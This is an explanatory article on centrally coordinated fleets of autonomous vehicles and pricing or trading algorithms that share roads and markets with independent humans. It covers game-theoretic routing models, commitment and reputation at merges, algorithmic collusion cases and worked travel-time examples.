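# Centrally coordinated AI fleets and the independent humans who share their environment

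## What is a centrally coordinated fleet?

A centrally coordinated fleet is a set of vehicles, price-setting programs, trading bots or customer-service agents that one firm or public body directs towards a single goal. The people who share a road or a market with the fleet mostly make their decisions independently. Transport researchers study the effect on journey times, and competition economists study the effect on prices.

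Suppose a thousand cars cross a river every morning, each using one of two bridges. The old bridge is close but narrow, and crossing it takes one minute for every fifty cars that choose it that day. The new bridge is farther away and always takes 20 minutes. Nine hundred drivers each choose a bridge based on how bad the old one was yesterday and last week. The other hundred cars belong to one company, and before the rush starts, a program at that company decides how many of them go over each bridge.

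Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulated a similar scene, with a thousand drivers, two routes and a fleet of connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) that replaces some of the drivers overnight. The fleet cars drive much as the others do, but one controller picks every fleet car's route, using full information on travel times and a forecast of what the human drivers will do.

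The company in this scene is the *operator*, the hundred cars are its *fleet*, and 10% is its *fleet share*. The other 900 drivers are *independent humans*. A *policy* is the rule or trained model that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A crude example is "take the new bridge if more than 950 cars used the old one yesterday". An operator need not own any cars. In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) define a coordinated fleet as vehicles under a central operator that minimises their average travel time, and they have navigation apps and ride-hailing services in mind.

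That average is an example of a *joint objective*, a goal computed over the whole fleet, and the choice of objective matters a great deal. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) describes it with two weights, one on the human drivers' travel time and one on the fleet's. The operator minimises the weighted sum, so a negative weight means that it tries to make that group slower. Jamróz and colleagues also consider a "social" fleet, which counts everybody's time equally. Here is what each objective does at the two bridges:

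| Operator's objective | Weights (humans, fleet) | Fleet cars on the old bridge | Commuters' journey | Fleet's average journey | Total, all 1,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fleet | – | – | 20 min | – | 20,000 min |
| Selfish | (0, 1) | 50 | 19 min | 19.5 min | 19,050 min |
| Altruistic | (1, 0) | 0 | 18 min | 20 min | 18,200 min |
| Social | (1, 1) | 0 | 18 min | 20 min | 18,200 min |
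| Malicious | (−1, 0) | 100 | 20 min | 20 min | 20,000 min |
| Competitive | (−1, 1) | 100 | 20 min | 20 min | 20,000 min |

With no fleet, all 1,000 drivers take the old bridge, because drivers keep switching to it as long as it is even slightly quicker. The selfish operator does better by sending 50 of its 100 cars the long way round. Those 50 still take 20 minutes, as they would have on the bridge, and the other 50 save a minute each. The 900 commuters also save a minute each, compared with an average of half a minute per fleet car.

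However, the example makes fleets look too good, because the new bridge never clogs and so nobody can end up worse off than before. On real roads, people can end up worse off. In simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, a small selfish fleet could shorten its own journeys by making human drivers' journeys longer.

### Same model, same vendor, same operator

Three arrangements look alike from the outside, because in all of them many agents behave in similar ways.

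Separate owners may run the same model, or models trained on the same data, while each makes its own decisions and pursues its own profit. This alone can hurt customers. Suppose two shops each use a program to decide who gets a discount, and each program wrongly refuses one bargain-hunter in five. If the errors are independent, one bargain-hunter in twenty-five is refused at both shops, but if both shops run the same program, one in five is. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when two competing firms both follow their algorithms' recommendations, consumers do worse the more closely the algorithms' errors match. They also find that a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate model because its errors match those of its rival's model.

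Separate owners may instead take their prices or routes from one vendor. *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), by the French Autorité de la concurrence and the German Bundeskartellamt, distinguishes two ways a vendor can align its clients. Alignment "at code level" means that competitors get the same or a related method. Alignment "at data level" means that the vendor draws on a common pool of information, which may include each client's confidential figures. The best-known dispute over pooled data concerns rental software. In its case against the vendor RealPage, as summarised in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the US Justice Department alleged that landlords coordinated rents through a program that combined their non-public data. In the most extreme cases, clients leave the decision entirely to the vendor.

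It is harder to tell whether a vendor's clients also share an objective. A vendor whose fee rises with its clients' revenue has a reason to want all of them to charge more, whatever each client asked for. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) found a way to measure whether bids serve a shared objective among large batteries in the Australian electricity market, whose owners let a vendor's software calculate and submit their bids. The study identifies moments when a battery held back power it could have sold at a profit, and recalculates the market outcome as if the battery had offered that power. It then estimates how much weight the bids put on the profits of rival-owned batteries that use the same vendor. The weight is 0 if each battery bids only for its owner's profit, and 1 if those rivals' profits count as much as the owner's.

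The estimate comes out close to 1, but only where the vendor handles more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity on offer near the market price. Below that share the test finds nothing. So a set of separately owned batteries, each with its own contract, can act much like one fleet once enough of them use the same software. (Eschenbaum infers this from the bids and not from the vendors' code, so how the software arrives at such behaviour remains open.)

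In the remaining arrangement, the one at the bridges, one operator directs every agent towards a joint objective. The agents have code, data, objective and actions in common, and the operator can decide that one agent should do worse so that the fleet does better. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) calls the traffic version, in which an operator centrally assigns vehicles to routes, "collective routing".

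| Arrangement | What the agents share | Traffic | Pricing | Trading | Customer service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate owners, same model | Code, perhaps training data | Private cars with identical route-planning software | Two shops whose discount programs make the same errors | Funds that each run a copy of one forecasting model | Shops that answer complaints with the same language model |
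| Separate owners, one vendor | Code, often data, sometimes the decision itself | Drivers who follow one navigation app | Landlords who take rents from one program | Battery owners who bid through one vendor | Shops that leave refund decisions to one contractor |
| One operator | Code, data, objective and actions | A robotaxi company that routes all its cars | A chain that sets prices in all its branches for total profit | A firm whose bots trade for a single account | A company whose agents handle every customer under one refund budget |

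Autonomous cars can also share an objective without sharing a controller. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares letting autonomous cars choose their own routes with having a central controller route them, where the aim in both cases is to reduce total travel time. If travel times are convex (each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before), the controller cannot reach a better equilibrium than the separate cars do. The result covers only equilibrium outcomes and only a benevolent goal, so it does not rule out that a selfish operator would gain from central control.

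### Terms from game theory and competition

A *Nash equilibrium* is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The selfish row of the first table is an example. With 900 commuters on the old bridge, the operator can't improve on its fifty-fifty split, and with that split, no commuter wants the slower bridge.

Traffic is at *user equilibrium* when drivers choose their own routes and none can save time by switching, as when all thousand cars use the old bridge and need 20 minutes. The *system optimum* is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. Here, that means 500 cars on each bridge, taking 10 minutes on the old one and 20 on the new one, for a total of 15,000 minutes instead of 20,000. The ratio between the two totals, here 4 to 3, is the *price of anarchy*. Drivers who choose their own routes will not stay at the system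 optimum, because anyone on the new bridge could save almost 10 minutes by switching.

*Commitment* means being bound to a course of action in a way that others can see and must adapt to. An operator that sends eighty cars over the old bridge every morning, whatever the traffic, has committed itself, and commuters have to plan around those cars.

The other terms come from the study of prices. A *supracompetitive price* is one above the level that competing sellers would reach if each maximised only its own profit. For example, if two filling stations would charge 1.60 a litre under competition but both charge 1.75, their price is supracompetitive. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses the Nash equilibrium of a single-round pricing game as its benchmark.

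*Tacit collusion* occurs when sellers' reactions to one another keep prices high without any agreement. Two filling stations, for example, may both keep their price at 1.75 because each owner expects the other to match any cut by lunchtime. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt explain that European law forbids agreements and concerted practices but lets a firm adapt to what its rivals do, so tacit collusion on its own is not an infringement. Prices can also stay high without the threat of a matching cut. *Learning to Charge More* proves that learning algorithms that share no data can, with some positive probability, settle permanently on prices above the competitive level, and warns that tests that look for retaliation may miss this.

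In a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, a common third party, the hub, coordinates rivals, who don't need to communicate with each other. The standard European example is the Lithuanian travel-booking system Eturas, which automatically reduced any discount above 3% to 3% for all the agencies that used it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agencies could be considered participants in a cartel only if they were aware of the message in which Eturas announced the cap.

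### The total and its distribution

Whether coordination improves or worsens a fleet's total result is a separate question from who gains or loses by it. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*. Three drivers who choose their own routes each take 5 minutes, or 15 in total. A coordinator can cut the total to 12, but only with journeys of 3, 3 and 6 minutes, which leaves one driver a minute worse off.

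Their remedy is for drivers to take turns. Over three days, each driver gets the fast route twice and the slow one once, so everyone averages 4 minutes. In simulations of Barcelona, this kind of rotation removed 670 vehicle-hours of excess travel while evening out drivers' average travel times. Half the rotations took 11 days or less to complete, but one in twenty took more than 90.

The scheme depends on a coordinator that wants a fair result and drivers who follow its instructions. A commercial operator has no duty to be fair to people outside its fleet, and may not treat its own customers equally either. Toso and colleagues point out that a provider may disadvantage some users to offer better service on average and so attract more users.

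Jamróz and colleagues report an "optimality gap", which is how far the average travel time is above the lowest possible average, and an "equity gap", which is the standard deviation of travel times across all drivers. With a large social fleet, the optimality gap falls to zero while the equity gap stays considerable. The standard deviation shows only that travel times are unequal. Finding out whether the humans or the fleet have the longer journeys requires comparing the two groups' averages, which Jamróz and colleagues also do.

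Competition authorities sometimes ask both questions explicitly. In 2018 Luxembourg's authority examined Webtaxi, a booking platform whose algorithm set binding fares for competing taxi firms. *Webtaxi*, an account from the legal publisher Lexxion, reports that the authority treated this price-fixing as a serious restriction but exempted it. The exemption required efficiency gains, and the authority accepted that the platform reduced empty trips. Customers also had to receive a fair share of the gains, and the authority cited shorter waits and fares that could not exceed the taximeter's. The fixed fares had to be indispensable, and competition had to survive, which the authority thought likely because only 26% of the country's taxis were on the platform. The authority relied partly on expected benefits, so the decision is better evidence that coordination can pass such a test than of how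 much passengers saved.

The European Research Council funds COeXISTENCE, a project on this conflict in city traffic. A small team in Kraków is trying to foresee what happens when people share cities with autonomous machines that compete with them for limited resources. The project runs from March 2023 to February 2028 with €1,494,405 of EU money, according to *Playing urban mobility games with intelligent machines*, its entry in the transport-research database TRIMIS. CORDIS's *Winning the urban mobility game with AI* describes the project's concern that machines' collective decisions could improve the performance of the whole system while humans face longer journeys, higher costs or pressure to change their habits. According to the proposal, earlier work had mostly looked at the benefits.

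The plan covered routes, pricing, fleet management and the choice between means of transport. CORDIS's *Playing urban mobility games with intelligent machines*, which reports progress to August 2025, concentrates on routes. It sets out four steps (simulate, discover, assess, mitigate). The first products include the rotation scheme of Hoffmann and colleagues and RouteRL, a Python package for simulating cities with both human drivers and autonomous vehicles.

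Fleets have barely begun to affect whole cities, so simulation is the natural place to start. In *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) judge that autonomous vehicles' share of traffic is still too small to influence routing significantly, even in Los Angeles or Beijing, though their source for this dates from 2024. They see this as a chance to design the market before the fleets are large.

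## Why can one operator of many agents gain an advantage over separate humans?

The operator of the hundred fleet cars at the two bridges has an advantage because it decides for all of them together, even though they drive no better than the commuters' cars. This lets it do things that separate drivers can't. It can take into account the delay that its cars cause one another, and accept a loss on some of them to benefit the rest. It can pool what they observe, spread experiments across them and change them all at once. It can also commit them to a course that other people then have to plan around, although people can sometimes use that commitment against it.

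### Gains and losses in one account

Each car that joins the old bridge adds 1.2 seconds to the journey of every other car on it. A commuter has no reason to care, because the delay falls on strangers, but when a fleet car joins, part of the delay falls on the operator's other cars. With 900 commuters and 50 fleet cars on the old bridge, the crossing takes 19 minutes. A 51st fleet car would save about a minute by switching from the new bridge, but it would delay the other 50 by 1.2 seconds each, or a minute in total, so the operator stops at 50. The larger the operator's share of the cars, the more of the total delay it takes into account, and an operator with all thousand cars would choose the system optimum.

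Central control can help everyone. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines 70,000 Super Bowl spectators who each tell their car to circle the block slowly until they leave the stadium. One car doing this is annoying, but 70,000 cause gridlock. A single operator of all those cars would be blocking its own cars, so it would have good reason to park them.

The same accounting tends to hurt customers when it is applied to prices. If an independent café raises its prices and ten customers leave, the owner loses all ten. A chain with a second branch round the corner may get four of them back, so it loses less from a price rise.

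Doing what is best for the fleet as a whole often means making some agents worse off. At the bridges, the 50 fleet cars on the new bridge take a minute longer than the 50 on the old one, which separate owners would not accept. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) describes a more active sacrifice. Autonomous cars can follow one another closely (platooning), but not while human drivers are between them. So an autonomous car slows down in front of a human, who gets impatient and changes lanes, and the autonomous cars close the gap.

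Grouping autonomous cars into platoons can greatly increase a road's capacity. Suppose cars are 5 metres long, the normal gap is 30 metres and the gap inside a platoon is 10. If half the cars are autonomous and the order is random, only one car in four is an autonomous car that follows another, and a lane holds about 33 cars per kilometre. If all the autonomous cars form a single platoon, the lane holds 40. Lazar and colleagues prove that rearranging cars from a random order can at most double a road's capacity.

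Everyone on the road can benefit from the extra room, including the driver who moved over. But an operator that cared only about its own cars could use the same technique. So far, the evidence for it comes from simulations in which each autonomous car influences one human at a time. Jamróz and colleagues also simulate a hostile, "disruptive" fleet that accepts a limited loss to make human drivers' journeys as long as possible.

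### Information, experiments and updates

The simulated humans in that study know only the travel times they have experienced. Each driver combines the latest travel time with an older estimate, so a driver who gave up on a route after a bad week can keep avoiding it long after the traffic has cleared. A fleet with cars on both routes gets current travel times for both every morning.

A fleet can also test new behavior faster than a single driver can. Suppose that edging forward at a stop sign makes other drivers wait 55% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 1,600 encounters with edging forward and another 1,600 without it. A driver who has ten such encounters a day would need most of a year to collect them, while a fleet of a thousand cars could do it in a day and then use the result in every car.

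Human reactions seem regular enough to learn. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) put people in a driving simulator and found that a linear model could capture how they accelerated in response to an automated car. People reacted differently to cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that adjusted to them.

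An operator can apply what it learns to all its agents at once. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its cars over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the remedy was a software update. Human drivers adapt one by one and more slowly. Jamróz and colleagues give their simulated traffic a hundred days to settle after the fleet arrives, and find that some fleet strategies work best if the traffic never settles.

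### Commitment in a merging game

Two cars arrive where two lanes merge into one, and each either goes or yields. If both yield, both wait, and if both go, they have to brake hard and work out which goes first. The table gives the delays in seconds.

| | Fleet car goes | Fleet car yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human goes | 20 each | human 0, fleet 4 |
| Human yields | human 4, fleet 0 | 3 each |

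In the first case, two ordinary drivers meet and neither can tell what the other will do. If the other car goes with probability *p*, a driver who goes loses 20*p* seconds on average, and one who yields loses 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 + *p*. The two losses are equal at *p* = 3/19, or about 16%. Below that it is better to go, and above it to yield. If both drivers go with that probability, they are in a Nash equilibrium (a "mixed" one, because the players randomise). Each driver expects to lose 60/19 seconds, about 3.2, and the pair loses 6.3. Most of that loss comes from both cars yielding, which happens in 71% of meetings.

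Now suppose one car belongs to a fleet that always goes, and the human knows it. The human loses 4 seconds by yielding and 20 by going, so the human yields. If the fleet always yields instead, the human can go and lose nothing.

| | Human's delay | Fleet car's delay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side committed | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 6.3 s |
| Fleet always goes | 4 s | 0 s | 4 s |
| Fleet always yields | 0 s | 4 s | 4 s |

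Committing the fleet either to always go or to always yield cuts the total by more than a third, because it ends the confusion. If the fleet always goes, it gains more than the whole saving and leaves the human 0.8 seconds worse off. The human gets the advantage if the fleet always yields.

An ordinary driver can't gain by resolving always to go, because nobody knows about the resolution. The same is true of a fleet that looks like everyone else, as long as it makes up less than 3/19 of the cars and meetings are random. Other drivers would go less often until the chance of meeting a car that goes was back to 3/19, and everybody would still lose 3.2 seconds per meeting. So for a small fleet, commitment pays only if people can recognise its cars. (An operator can also commit to routes, or to prices by repricing faster than its rivals, and later sections take up both.)

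### How a reputation forms

People will yield to the fleet only if they expect it to go. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows how such an expectation can arise. In its model, one long-run player meets a stream of opponents who each play once but have seen all previous play. The opponents think it possible, however unlikely, that the long-run player is a type that always plays the one action it would most like to be committed to. The paper proves that a patient enough long-run player then gets nearly its full commitment payoff in any Nash equilibrium, even if it is not that type, because it can imitate one.

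The proof in *Reputation* (Manea, 2016), a set of MIT lecture slides, also limits how long this takes. In the merging game, humans yield once they think the chance that a fleet car will go is more than 3/19. Suppose they initially put the chance that the fleet is the always-go type at 1 in 1,000. Each time a car goes when they had put the chance of that at 3/19 or less, Bayes' rule multiplies their belief in the always-go type by at least 19/3. The first such surprise raises the belief from 0.1% to at least 0.6%, the second to at least 4% and the third to at least 25%. A fourth would raise it above 100%, so there can be at most three. In general, the number of surprises is at most ln *μ* / ln *π*, where *μ* is the initial belief and *π* is the threshold (here 3/19).

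In the worst case, the fleet loses 20 seconds in each of three meetings and nothing afterwards. It would lose about the same 60 seconds in total over 19 ordinary meetings. The operator's patience matters because the losses come first. If it values each meeting at 99% of the one before, its average loss is at most 0.6 seconds per meeting, compared with 3.2 without a reputation. If it values each at only half the one before, the limit rises to 17.5 seconds, which is too high to guarantee an advantage. A large fleet completes 19 merges very quickly, so its operator can easily be patient.

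The model's assumption that opponents are short-lived seems reasonable for real fleets. Most drivers meet a local fleet many times, but no one driver can change the fleet's policy by holding out, so each may as well do what is best in the current encounter.

People can also recognise many fleet cars, and they respond to the label itself. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test in the Netherlands with 18 drivers, all men. A Toyota Prius approached each of them at 40 km/h, and they signalled the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of it. The same professional drove the Prius every time, but in some runs it had a "Self-driving" sticker and a fake lidar sensor on the roof. The drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car with the sticker. Gaps shrank further after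 some of them read that the car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. The test was small and nobody pulled out, but it separates the effect of the label from that of the driving style, which traffic recordings can't do.

The requirement that opponents see all previous play fits less well. If each person learned only from their own encounters, the operator might have to go through three bad meetings with every driver in the city, and might never meet most of them often enough to make up the lost time. What people do see can also be ambiguous. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier video research on self-driving cars that stop for no obvious reason, which makes it unclear whether they are yielding. Some of these cars seemed to wait for another driver and then moved off just as that driver did.

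On the other hand, people generalise quickly from one car to the whole fleet. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a San Francisco pedestrian said that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front end. He correctly concluded from this one encounter that the company had made its software more aggressive. Because all the cars run on the same operator's software, one car's behaviour is good evidence about the others.

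The same episode shows that a fleet's behavior can change over time. Waymo's cars had been extremely polite for years, and people who had learned to rely on that suddenly could no longer do so. If an operator keeps changing every car at once, people have less reason to trust its fleet's reputation.

Levine and Fudenberg caution that different policies can look the same when players don't move simultaneously. A driver who always waits for robotaxis, for example, never finds out whether they would have braked. This doesn't harm the operator in the merging game, because it wants the driver to wait.

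The hardest condition to meet is that people must think the committed type is possible. Hardly anyone believes that a robotaxi would crash rather than wait, though people readily believe that it will always stop.

### When people exploit a cautious fleet

Millard-Ball's argument about pedestrians rests on the predictable caution of autonomous cars. Today, pedestrians usually let cars pass even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An autonomous car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian can step out safely as long as the car has enough distance to brake. In a game of chicken, a driver who would rather die than swerve has an advantage, but an autonomous car can't be that kind of driver. Pedestrians may even gain by acting unpredictably, because this forces a cautious car to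 slow down. Cyclists can take the middle of the lane.

In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball writes that passengers would feel as if they were riding through a street full of small children with no adults around. As a result, he expects autonomous cars to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. The argument holds only if people know which cars are autonomous. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, he expects uncertainty about this to keep pedestrians careful while such cars are still rare.

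Some people do behave as he predicted. An Austin driver quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger complained that other cars "dare to cut in front of" the robotaxi, and another described constant hard braking in Wuhan.

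Measurements from traffic are harder to interpret. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of Waymos with 3,172 ahead of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymos and 9.57 metres ahead of humans, and a similar difference remained when they matched the cars' speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%).

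Drivers who cut in front of Waymos may be exploiting them, or they may have noticed that Waymos brake smoothly and judged correctly that a shorter gap is safe. Alhuraish and colleagues consider both explanations possible. They add that Waymos keep a larger distance from the car ahead, which may create the openings. The typical car that cut in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so it was already pulling away.

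*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) used the same Waymo dataset, but its results suggest the opposite. It classified drivers in 7,636 lane changes as cooperative or uncooperative based on how they moved. Human drivers cooperated with 32% of the Waymos that merged ahead of them and 25% of the humans who did. When humans merged, 61% did so cooperatively ahead of a Waymo, compared with 57% ahead of another human. Among gentle merges alone, humans still made room more often for Waymos (37.5% against 28%), so Waymos' gentler merging doesn't seem to fully explain the first difference.

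Chung and colleagues rarely found a game of chicken in these lane changes, but they define the game narrowly. Their definition requires that two drivers do better in total when both cooperate than when one takes advantage of the other. The merging game above doesn't qualify, because the drivers lose 6 seconds in total when both cooperate and only 4 when one takes advantage. They also warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies and that their study is mainly about method. Neither study can show how people treat today's Waymos, because the dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, before the cars became more assertive.

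Waymo made that change deliberately. A senior product director told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary to expand in San Francisco. In terms of the merging game, the company moved away from always yielding but did not go as far as never yielding.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a formal version of this compromise. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approach each other, each becomes more likely to yield, but there is always some chance that the vehicle won't. Coming uncomfortably close may be enough of a threat, without a collision. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a safety passenger who could stop it.

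The pedestrians became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts, and the vehicle went first in 43% of the contested moments. That percentage means little by itself, because the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting position to make the contests close. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds, presumably because they knew that nobody would let the vehicle hit them. The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose.

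## When should a selfish fleet lengthen other drivers' journeys, in theory?

If everyone travels between the same two places by separate parallel routes, a selfish fleet should either shorten other drivers' journeys or leave them unchanged once traffic has settled. It can lengthen them when drivers with different destinations share roads, or when an operator commits to its routes before the others choose theirs.

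### The mixed routing game

Transport researchers study this question with a *mixed routing game*, in which human drivers and a fleet use the same roads. In *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, Battifarano and Qian (2023) trace the model to a 1988 paper by Harker, who had freight companies and privatised city transport in mind.

Every human takes the quickest route. The operator wants the lowest total travel time for its fleet, so it compares routes by their *marginal delay*:

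*d*(*F*) + *f* · *d*′(*F*)

Here *d*(*F*) is the travel time on a road with *F* cars, of which *f* belong to the fleet. The first term is the time that one more fleet car would spend on the road. The second is the delay that car would cause the rest of the fleet, since it adds *d*′(*F*) to each of the *f* fleet journeys. This delay is why the operator stopped at 50 cars on the old bridge. The operator moves cars between routes until all the routes that the fleet uses have the same marginal delay.

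A human driver follows the same formula with *f* = 0, and a planner seeking the system optimum would use *f* = *F*. A selfish fleet's *f* is between these values, which suggests that everyone should benefit as the fleet grows. This is nearly right on parallel routes.

### Two routes and a thousand drivers

Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose between routes A and B, which take

*t*<sub>A</sub> = 5(1 + (*q*<sub>A</sub>/500)²) and *t*<sub>B</sub> = 15(1 + (*q*<sub>B</sub>/800)²)

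minutes when *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> cars use them. A is short but clogs quickly. Without a fleet, about 755 drivers take A, 245 take B, and everyone needs 16.4 minutes. At the system optimum only about 597 take A. Their journey then takes 12.1 minutes, the others need 18.8, and the average is 14.8.

Now suppose a company takes over 200 of the cars, 151 of them on A and 49 on B. One more car on A adds 1.8 seconds to every journey there, compared with 0.7 seconds on B, so the fleet's cars delay one another mostly on A. The operator moves 96 of them to B. That makes A quicker than B, so humans switch from B to A until 96 of them have taken the places of the fleet's cars. The routes again carry 755 and 245 cars, and everyone, including the fleet, needs 16.4 minutes. The marginal delay is now 18.1 minutes on both routes, so the operator has no reason to move any more cars.

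This refilling works as long as there are humans on B. To keep its marginal delays equal, the fleet needs 38 cars on A for every 100 on B. When it has taken all 245 places on B, it has 93 cars on A, for a total of 338, or about 34% of the vehicles. Below that share, a selfish fleet changes nobody's travel time. This assumes that humans switch whenever the other route is faster, which drivers with fixed tastes and slow learning may not do. Traffic counts would be the same as before the fleet arrived, although a city that knew the fleet's size and objective could still work out where its cars were.

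Above 34%, no humans are left on B to switch back to A. The operator can therefore relieve A, where all the humans are, by moving more cars to B.

| Fleet share | Fleet cars on A | Fleet cars on B | Humans' journey | Fleet's average | Everyone's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 55 | 145 | 16.4 min | 16.4 min | 16.4 min |
| 34% | 93 | 245 | 16.4 min | 16.4 min | 16.4 min |
| 50% | 209 | 291 | 15.0 min | 16.2 min | 15.6 min |
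| 75% | 398 | 352 | 13.4 min | 15.5 min | 15.0 min |
| 100% | 597 | 403 | – | 14.8 min | 14.8 min |

Battifarano and Qian give a formula for the threshold on any set of parallel routes. It starts with the number of cars on each route at user equilibrium, multiplied by *d*′, the delay that one more car adds to each journey on that route. The smallest of these products, *K*, belongs to the route that the fleet will fill first. The threshold is the sum of *K*/*d*′ over all the routes in use. Here *K* is about 2.8 minutes, on route B, and the threshold is 93 + 245 = 338 cars.

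The formula also explains why a fleet of only 100 cars helped everyone at the two bridges. Without the fleet, no commuters used the new bridge, so none could switch back to the old one, and the threshold was zero.

### What holds on parallel routes in general

The threshold also applies with other numbers and road layouts. Toso and colleagues prove that in any road network with a single origin and a single destination, if a fleet of some size uses only routes that humans also use, then neither that fleet nor any smaller one changes the total travel time. In such an equilibrium, we can turn the same proportion of the fleet's cars on every route into human drivers without moving them. Each road carries as much traffic as before. The new human drivers have no reason to switch, because other humans already used their routes, which must therefore be the quickest. The fleet's second term, *f* ·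 *d*′, shrinks by the same proportion on every route it uses, so its marginal delays stay equal across those routes. Neither the humans nor the fleet can gain by changing routes, and this remains true all the way down to a fleet of zero.

Above the threshold, the guarantee for other drivers does depend on parallel routes. In the first version of their paper, Toso and colleagues show that the quickest travel time never rises as the fleet's share grows, if travel times are convex and each group keeps using the same set of routes. If the humans' routes did get slower, they would have to be carrying more cars. That would leave fewer cars on the routes that only the fleet uses, so the marginal delay there would fall. The larger fleet would then have more cars on the shared routes, where the marginal delay would rise. The operator would move cars away from the shared routes, so this can't be an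 equilibrium.

Wan (2012) shows in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that, on parallel routes with any number of fleets ("coalitions"), nobody does worse on average than they would without the fleets. Independent drivers do at least as well as the members of any fleet, and small fleets do at least as well as large ones. If some members leave a fleet to drive independently, the existing independent drivers do worse.

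The operator may find this less reassuring. In the example with a 50% share, the fleet's routing saves humans 1.4 minutes each but saves its own customers only 0.2 minutes on average. Any one customer could save about another minute by leaving the fleet, but if enough of them left, everyone would lose the gain. Battifarano and Qian suggest that people may accept slower routes in return for other benefits, such as freedom to do other things during the ride.

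*Coalitions in Routing Games* (Blocq and Orda, 2013) shows that, on parallel routes, outsiders do a coalition the most harm by driving as ordinary selfish individuals. So while the operator's fleet is small, the commuters who refill route A already harm it as much as deliberate saboteurs could.

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2006) introduced the *price of collusion* to measure how such groups affect everybody. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) defines it as the total travel time after drivers form coalitions divided by the total without any, taking the worst equilibrium in each case. With a 50% fleet on routes A and B, it is 15.6/16.4, or 0.95. Hayrapetyan and colleagues proved that collusion reduces the total on parallel routes, so the price of collusion there is at most 1.

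### Drivers with different destinations

Battifarano and Qian constructed a small network in which the price of collusion is above 1. Their units are abstract but can stand for thousands of cars and minutes of travel. A long road takes 50 minutes plus one minute for every thousand cars on it, and a short road takes 10 minutes for every thousand cars. To reach their destinations, 13,000 cars have to use the long road and 2,750 have to use the short one, while another 1,000 can choose. Without a fleet, all 1,000 choose the short road, which then takes 37.5 minutes, compared with 63 on the long one. This split is also the system optimum.

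The fleet consists of 3,800 cars, or 23% of the traffic. It includes 1,000 of the cars that must take the long road, all 2,750 that must take the short one, and only 50 of those that can choose. When the operator decides where to send these 50, it faces the following delays per extra car:

| | Long road | Short road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car's own journey | 63 min | 37.5 min |
| Delay to other fleet cars | 1 min | 28 min |
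| **Total that the operator counts** | **64 min** | **65.5 min** |
| Delay to all other cars | 13 min | 37.5 min |
| **Total for everyone** | **76 min** | **75 min** |

The operator sends 50 of its cars down the long road, even though each of them loses more than 25 minutes, because each of the 2,750 fleet cars on the short road then saves half a minute. The fleet saves 47.5 minutes overall. The 950 humans on the short road also save half a minute each, but the 12,000 humans on the long road lose three seconds each, a loss the operator doesn't count. Humans lose 125 minutes overall, so total travel time for everyone rises by 77.5 minutes.

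Humans can't undo the damage here by refilling the short road, because the only ones who could move to it are already on it, and the 12,000 on the long road have no alternative. The total rises because the operator has most of its cars on one road while most of the humans are on the other, and it ignores the delay to those humans when it moves cars onto their road.

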